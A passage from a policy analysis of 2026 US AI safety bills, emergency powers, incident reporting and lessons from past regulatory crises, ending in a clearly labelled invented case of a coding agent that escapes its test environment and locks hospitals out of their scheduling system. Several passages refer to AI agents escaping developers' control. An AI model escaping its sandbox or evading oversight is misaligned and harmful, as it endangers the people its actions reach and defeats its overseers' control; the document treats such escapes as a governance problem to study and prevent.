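It is also unclear what the verifiers would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan from OpenAI for relying on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, and under it each would-be verifier would propose its own methods. Competition could produce better tests, but at first the Under Secretary would have little basis for choosing among them.

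Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard could be weak. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 9% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected loss would be $90 billion, so it would pass, even if the developer could spend $1 billion to cut the risk to 1% and the expected loss to $10 billion. Requiring developers to take every precaution worth more than it costs would avoid this problem.

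### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding based on current facts, so the government could restrict a model for at most 135 days before having to justify the restriction again. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

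The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office adds that the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Because of these limits, an order issued on a false alarm would do less harm than a permanent ban.

The trigger is less carefully designed. The bill specifies the size of the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) but not how likely it must be, so two secretaries could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same test result. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes several recent proposals on similar grounds.

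### The Senate draft and two November plans

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Citing Reuters, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have and had not published any text.

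Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let states adopt stricter rules. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

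| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Senate draft, September | SAFE AI outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strongest power | Breaking the draft's rules | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Government judges a model unsafe | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Strongest power | Fines and court orders | Suspending development, release or internal use | Blocking release | Stopping a dangerous model |
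| Who checks models or safeguards | Licensed private verifiers hired by developers | The same, for very large developers | In dispute; Klobuchar wants government experts involved | Outside reviewers |
| State laws | Displaces those on model development | Displaces those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Displaces state AI laws | Lets states go further |
| Expiry | Preemption ends after three years | Emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; preemption is permanent | No text published | None in the sponsors' announcement |

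The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Bureau of AI wrote on 23 November that neither House plan had become law.

### What the public wants

Americans have favoured AI rules for some time. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% said it should develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, 58% worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 21% that it would go too far.

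Public concern about AI has also lasted. In Pew surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. The small drop since 2023 may not contradict Downs's issue-attention cycle, because Pew's question measures people's attitude to AI, not how much attention they pay to it. The question also covers everyday worries, such as jobs and privacy, not only disasters.

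All these polls came before the 2026 incidents. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, but one poll cannot show how much the incidents changed people's minds.

Whether this concern changes votes is less clear. Large majorities of both parties chose safety rules in Gallup's poll, so the issue gives voters little reason to switch sides. People can also support a rule but choose candidates based on prices or immigration.

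There is better evidence that organised pressure influences legislators. In June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and in July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a much narrower preemption clause. Experts and other groups had also asked for changes, so the advertisements may be only part of the reason.

### Too much or too little?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, is among the critics who say Washington is overcorrecting. This criticism is strongest when applied to the emergency powers, which would let a political appointee halt a company's main product because of a loosely defined risk. A future administration could use them against a company it disliked.

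A mistaken order could also be expensive. If a model earned $30 billion a year, suspending it for 135 days would cost its developer about $11 billion in revenue, before counting any harm to customers. If the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion, the order would have to reduce the disaster's probability by more than about one percentage point to justify that loss, and nobody can yet measure such risks that precisely.

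The coalition that wrote to the Senate argues the opposite, that voluntary measures are too weak. It says companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets them choose what to disclose. It asks for government standards and mandatory independent audits.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Those who warn of overcorrection are criticizing bills that Congress has not passed, while those who see weakness are criticizing the federal policy now in force, which remains largely voluntary. On the evidence available since the summer, the lack of a federal duty to report escapes looks like an underreaction. Reporting would be a small burden for a large developer, and officials need the reports to judge whether stronger measures are necessary.

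The case for emergency powers is less certain. A serious escape might leave no time to pass a law, so some power to act is reasonable, but Congress should define more precisely what triggers it. The Senate's plan to block releases would also not cover models that escape during testing, before release.

### What remains undecided

A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, possibly under different committee leaders. The disputes over who should test models and what should trigger an emergency order would continue in the new Congress.

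Preemption may be the hardest dispute to settle. Companies want one national standard, while the coalition wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. California is already preparing mandatory standards, and the FRONTIER Act's July text could block any requirement for outside audits in them. The European Commission is also examining the summer's incidents and may act before Congress does.

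Senator Jerry Moran has proposed a separate bill that would avoid some of these disputes by dealing only with incident reports. PYMNTS reports that Moran thinks it could pass more easily than a broad package. The bill would fill the clearest gap in federal policy, but it could also weaken the bargaining position of supporters of stricter rules. Companies that want preemption have a reason to accept audits and verifiers as part of the same deal, and Congress would still have to negotiate that deal after passing the easier bill.

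## What the cases share, and which design choices they support

Legislators who return to AI safety in 2027 will choose among designs, most of which governments have already tried on AI or in other fields. The table compares the nine cases, with two rows each for nuclear power and aviation because each led to two very different decisions.

| Case | Trigger | Time to decision | Evidence at the time | Later weakened | Survived | Did harm fall? |
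|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | Love Canal leak | 2 years | Good on the leak, poor on illness | Industry taxes, for about 25 years | Clean-up programme | Probably, close to sites |
| Dutch legionella rules | 31 deaths | 8 days | Good on the disease, no cost estimate | Duties for lower-risk buildings | Duties for higher-risk sites | Unknown |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron, then WorldCom | 9 months | Good on the fraud, mixed on remedies | Control audits at small companies | Most of the Act | Accounts improved, cause unclear |
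| US nuclear rules | Three Mile Island | 6 months to the inquiry's report | Good | NRC's freedom to add costly demands | Training, industry inspections | Probably |
| German reactor closures | Fukushima | Days for 8 reactors, under 4 months for 9 | Gave no technical reason for immediate closure | Final closing date, by a few months | The closures | No, air pollution deaths probably rose |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Lion Air crash | 4½ months to grounding | Alarming estimate, untested assumption | One deadline, for two MAX versions | Tighter certification law | Unclear |
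| 1,500-hour rule | Colgan Air crash | 18 months | Weak for the number chosen | Hours for military pilots and some graduates | The general minimum | Crashes fell, rule's share unclear |
| EU AI Act | None, then ChatGPT | 3 years | Mostly opinion | Dates for high-risk duties | Duties for general-purpose models | Too early |
| California's SB 53 | Experts' warnings | 2½ years | Thin on catastrophe | Audits, before passage | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Too early |
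| Chatbot laws | Teenagers' deaths | 1 year from the first lawsuit | Good on failed safeguards, poor on cause of death | Audits | Suicide protocols | Unknown |
| Federal AI bills | Claude Mythos, escaped agents | No law yet | Good on the escapes, thin on catastrophe | Preemption, in one bill | Nothing enacted | Not applicable |

The speed of a response is a poor guide to its quality. Dutch ministers acted within days and went too far, but the FAA waited months after the first 737 MAX crash to ground the plane, and a second one crashed in the meantime. Congress took far longer to set a requirement for pilots' experience and still chose a poorly supported number.

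A rule's survival is no better as a guide. Well-organised supporters can preserve a rule, as they did the 1,500-hour minimum, and a rule can also last because it is hard to reverse, as Germany's closures were.

The clearest pattern across the cases is how the rules weakened. Opponents won exemptions, later dates and narrower definitions, or a programme ran short of money, but no legislature repealed any of these laws outright. Drafters therefore have more reason to guard against this kind of weakening than against repeal, which is less likely.

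These nine hand-picked cases are useful for showing how a design can work and how it has failed, but they cannot prove that any design choice causes a good result. They are famous because something dramatic happened, so they leave out quiet rules that worked and dangers that nobody noticed. All come from rich democracies, and the four AI cases have almost no results yet. Patterns among the cases could also be coincidences. If someone compared nine cases on 50 yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one feature perfectly separated the successes from the failures.

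### An inquiry before promises

A minister who promises a particular measure within days finds it hard to back down when investigators find a different cause. Promising an inquiry, with a date for its findings, gives the public an answer without committing anyone to a remedy. The Dutch study linked premature promises, among other factors, to overreaction. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission reported within about six months, and most of the new rules addressed something that had gone wrong.

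An inquiry helps only if it comes before the decision and people listen to it. Germany asked two commissions for advice after it had already taken eight reactors offline. At Love Canal, the governor's expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its findings had almost no effect.

An inquiry can also give officials a respectable excuse to do nothing. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA waited for Boeing's fix despite its own alarming estimate of the risk. A statute should therefore set a deadline for the inquiry and let officials impose temporary restrictions while it is under way. The investigators should also belong to a separate body from the one that writes the rules, as they do in American aviation.

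### Emergency powers that are narrow and expire

A temporary order allows time for the inquiry. It does the least damage if it covers one model or one use and lapses unless officials publish new evidence for renewing it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would roughly follow this pattern.

Germany complicates the case for expiry dates. Its first reactor shutdowns were supposed to last three months, but none of those reactors ran again. They could physically have restarted that summer, but the politics had changed, and the expiry date could not reverse that. The grounding of the 737 MAX had no end date, yet it ended after 20 months, when the FAA approved a redesign. A clear condition for lifting an order may matter as much as its expiry date.

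Some supporters of AI regulation would rather not create such powers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), a plan for preparing governments to regulate AI, deliberately omits them because a government could use them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in contract talks. They concede that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

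That is a strong argument for limiting any new power, but a weaker one for creating none. A frightened government without a suitable power will probably stretch an old one, such as the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote for other purposes and with other safeguards. A narrow power with a defined trigger and a quick court hearing looks safer, provided the law also stops officials from using the older, broader one instead.

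### Scheduled review

Planned adaptive regulation refers to rules that come with a commitment to re-examine them and an organised effort to collect new facts for that review. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) covers a meeting the council held on the subject in London in 2016. Jonathan Wiener, who helped plan that meeting, and Lori Bennear have since distinguished two ways for a rule to adapt. Officials can review the evidence and decide whether to change the rule (discretionary), or the rule can change by itself when a measured quantity crosses a set level (automatic).

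Banking regulation includes an automatic rule. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have scored the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold must hold more capital and accept closer supervision, without a new vote. But an automatic rule is only as good as its measure, and companies will learn to stay just below the threshold.

Discretionary review allows for judgement, but officials can ignore it. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality limits every five years, but the agency has often finished late, after being sued. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) examined eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024. Nearly all of them require reviews, typically every three to five years, but only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports the semiconductor industry, set out proper indicators for judging how well the law is working. Under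 all eight, only the Commission can start a revision, so a national regulator that spots a problem has to persuade the Commission to act.

If no one has collected data on a rule by its review date, the review will just be another argument. *Evidence-First Regulation*, a proposal from George Washington University, would have agencies plan what they must measure after adopting a rule and list the value judgements that no data can settle, both at the time of adoption. The FAA planned this kind of measurement on a small scale when it tried letting Boeing issue safety certificates again.

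Schrepel accepts the main objection, that rules officials can change at will threaten legal certainty and invite arbitrary enforcement. The experience of American nuclear builders supports this objection. Fixed review dates reduce the problem, because companies know when a rule might change and can rely on it until then. Lobbyists also know when to press for changes, but if a review ends in deadlock, the rule stays in force, whereas under a sunset clause it would expire.

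### Technical thresholds an agency can update

An agency can change a numerical threshold in months, while a legislature may need years and will reopen the rest of the law. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047's $100 million cost requirement as an example. Five months after legislators passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

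The example is good, but updating the cost figure alone would not have brought DeepSeek's base model under the bill. Training the model took roughly 3 × 10^24 calculations, so an agency would also have had to cut the bill's compute threshold to about a thirtieth of its level, which would have covered many less capable models. Sometimes an agency has to replace the measure itself, and it needs the power to do so.

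Flexible thresholds also tend to loosen over time, as they did under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. Schrepel warns that a law that permits only loosening may lead to capture by industry, while one that permits only tightening risks overregulation. The FRONTIER Act would allow its compute threshold only to be loosened.

The usual objection to letting an agency set the threshold is that its staff, unlike legislators, don't answer to voters. The US Supreme Court has also recently limited how much power Congress can give agencies. A sensible compromise is for the legislature to set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 calculations, and let the agency move the threshold within it after publishing its reasons. The AI Act already gives the European Commission more freedom than this.

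### Incident and near-miss reports

Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from the news. Volunteers collect these stories in the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Researchers and officials use it because they have few alternatives, but its contents depend on what journalists found interesting.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.12, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation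 in the other. Allowing for delays in media reporting barely raised the correlation.

Cruise is the clearest example of the contrast between news coverage and collision records. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations that month. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to near zero because its cars were off the road. The news-based measure rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months, as reporters covered the scandal. Someone relying on the news would have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

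The rise was not statistically significant, and the news measure covers every self-driving company, while the fall concerns Cruise alone. The comparison shows that the news record did not reflect a large and obvious improvement, but not that such records usually move in the wrong direction.

A database built from news can reproduce the availability heuristic while looking like authoritative data. Abraham and colleagues describe a small cascade that began this way. In early 2026 the database's own blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian*, relying on that informal post, reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The claim may well be true, but the report made it seem more authoritative without adding any evidence.

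Companies seem to find few of the publicly known failures themselves. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used keywords to code 480 incidents from the same database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 5% of them. Faults that companies catch early and fix quietly never appear in the news, so the true share is probably higher. They also found that 87.5% of internally detected incidents met the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement at least partly, against 5.3% of the others. That gap is close to circular, because they decided whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light.

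Mandatory reports fix part of this, if they come with a measure of use. Six escapes in a month could mean agents have become more dangerous, or only that people are running more of them. California can tell the difference for cars because it also collects miles driven. An AI law would need a similar measure, such as the hours agents spend working with access to outside systems.

Near misses belong in the reports too, including the many that SB 53's narrow definition leaves out.

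Companies object that reports expose them to punishment and bad headlines, and some will hide information. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the accident with federal officials. An AI law could copy aviation's penalty waiver for prompt reports while punishing concealment heavily. Making sure someone reads the reports is a harder problem. The FAA had data on close encounters near Reagan airport before the fatal collision there.

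### Rules drafted before a crisis

In a crisis, legislators adopt whatever proposals are ready. Romano criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on these grounds, but this tendency is also the best argument for preparing good proposals in advance.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, compares three earlier crises to examine how an AI crisis could lead to global coordination. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act together within weeks because they already had staff, powers and a shared understanding of how bank failures spread. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally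 because no institution was responsible for an international response. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts but led to almost no lasting international arrangements, amid disputes about its origin and distrust of experts.

The paper concludes that reform is most likely when the cause is clear, the harm hits all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist. Three cases are too few to establish four conditions, and people still dispute how well the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked. But the response to Chernobyl also fits the pattern. Governments agreed on binding conventions on nuclear accidents within months, during the Cold War, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to host the talks.

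These conditions are relevant to a long-running debate among people who worry about AI. Some hope for a "warning shot", an event that reveals a grave danger without causing a catastrophe. Politicians can respond to a demonstrated failure more easily than to a forecast, since governments are better at reacting than at anticipating. Sceptics reply that an event only serves as a warning if people already know what it means. Developers can dismiss an AI's harmless escape as a bug and patch it, and after several such incidents the public may get used to them. An AI-assisted cyberattack might also lead governments to buy more AI for defence.

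The escapes of summer 2026 have so far partly supported each side. They changed the mood in Washington and led Newsom to revive ideas he had vetoed, but five months later Congress had passed nothing. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency now. Chatham House takes a middle position, arguing that crises often produce some kind of governance, but that its quality depends largely on earlier preparation.

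Winter and Bullock have worked out what such preparation would involve for a national government. Under "radical optionality", a government avoids heavy rules for now and builds up its ability to regulate well later. It collects reports from developers, protects whistleblowers, tests models, helps companies secure them against theft and hires experts before it needs them. The burden can be small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

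They would spend almost unlimited public money on this, reasoning that if AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for. That reasoning would justify nearly any budget, so it doesn't help choose between two measures. The individual proposals are easier to defend than the general principle, since hiring 50 good engineers costs little compared with one badly aimed rule.

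Critics worry that a government with a policy tool at hand will use it where it isn't needed. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, but answer that most of their measures gather information and would be hard to abuse. Romano's objection is harder for them to answer, because a rule drafted in advance, like Levitt's ban on consulting by auditors, may not fit the crisis that arrives. Agencies can reduce this risk by drafting several options and recording what an inquiry would have to find to justify using each one.

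### When waiting is the dangerous choice

All of this tends to support gathering facts first. The strongest objection is that some harms cannot be undone, and that AI can change more in six months than investigators can learn in that time.

As a rough calculation, suppose a hurried rule has a 50% chance of wasting $20 billion, and a six-month inquiry would cut that chance to 20%. The inquiry saves $6 billion on average. If the hurried rule would have prevented a $1 trillion disaster, waiting is a mistake if the delay raises the chance of that disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. For a disaster a hundred times worse, the threshold is 0.006 points, far smaller than officials could measure.

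The same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction, since someone can always imagine a larger disaster. It also holds only if the hurried rule works. Winter and Bullock add that restrictions in democracies might only move the research elsewhere, and that powerful AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. Even if officials cannot wait for proof that the danger is real, they need some evidence that a measure would reduce it.

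Temporary orders reduce the conflict because a government can stop one model for 45 days while it investigates. Standing duties help more, because if developers must already secure their models and test their controls, the government does not need to pass a new law immediately after a model escapes.

But regulation that relies on learning from near misses works only if near misses come before a disaster. If the first serious failure of control were irreversible, reports and inquiries would come too late, and only limits adopted beforehand on weaker evidence could have helped. None of the nine cases involved harm of that kind, so they offer little guidance on how strict such limits should be.

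### An invented incident

The following example is invented. A country has passed a statute with all six features. It covers every general-purpose model made by a large developer, and a separate board investigates incidents. A developer called Larkmoor is testing an agent that writes software. The agent escapes its test environment and locks a group of hospitals out of their appointment system for nine hours. Nobody dies, but clinics cancel 4,000 appointments.

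On day 1 Larkmoor reports the escape, because the statute waives penalties for prompt reports and penalizes failure to report. The minister says what officials know and don't know, and promises the board's first findings in 30 days but no particular rule. She also orders Larkmoor to stop running that agent with internet access for up to 45 days. The legal trigger is that the agent left its developer's control and Larkmoor cannot yet show that every copy has stopped. The company's other products stay on sale.

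By day 30 the board has found the cause, faulty software that two other developers also use. One of them had reported a harmless escape through the same fault four months earlier. Newspapers report, correctly, that escapes have tripled in a year, from two a month to six. Over the same year, the hours agents work rose from 10 million a month to 60 million, so the escape rate halved, from 0.2 to 0.1 per million hours. The board warns that this rate is uncertain because there have been so few escapes. It tells all three developers to fix the fault, and the minister lifts the order once Larkmoor has done so.

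On day 180 the board publishes its full report. The agency had drafted three standards for containing agents before the incident, and it now adopts the one that addresses the cause, with an estimate of its cost. It also lowers the compute threshold, within the range the statute allows, to cover a smaller company that uses the same software. Half the developers, chosen by lot, have to comply six months before the rest, so that reviewers can compare the two groups.

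In year 3, agents work 300 million hours a month and escape 12 times, a rate of 0.04 per million hours. The rate has fallen by 60%, but the number of escapes has doubled. Both figures matter because the rate measures how well the safeguards work and the number measures how much danger the public faces. The developers that had to comply first also improved first, so the standard probably helped. The review keeps the standard but drops a weekly manual check that cost $30 million a year and caught nothing the automatic checks had missed.

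### How the statute could still fail

Suppose two patients had died during those nine hours, an opposition leader had called for a ban on agents that evening, and the minister, facing an election, had promised one before the board met. The statute could not have prevented this, because a legislature can always pass another law. At most, an earlier law can give the minister something else to announce, which makes the haste of a ban more obvious.

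Neglect would cause harm earlier and less visibly. The real chance to prevent the incident came four months before it, with the harmless escape. If the agency had only two people reading reports, they might not have opened the one about that escape. Earmarked fees from developers would give the agency steadier funding than the yearly budget, though legislators can let fees lapse, as Congress did with Superfund's taxes. It would also help to have a legal right to sue the agency over a missed review, like the one that pushes the EPA to act.

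Lobbyists would probably try to change the statute's definitions rather than its headline promises. Between day 30 and day 180, Larkmoor's trade association might propose narrowing the definition of "escape" to escapes that cause injury or serious damage. This one-line change would sound reasonable, but it would remove nearly every near miss from the record and immediately lower the reported rate.
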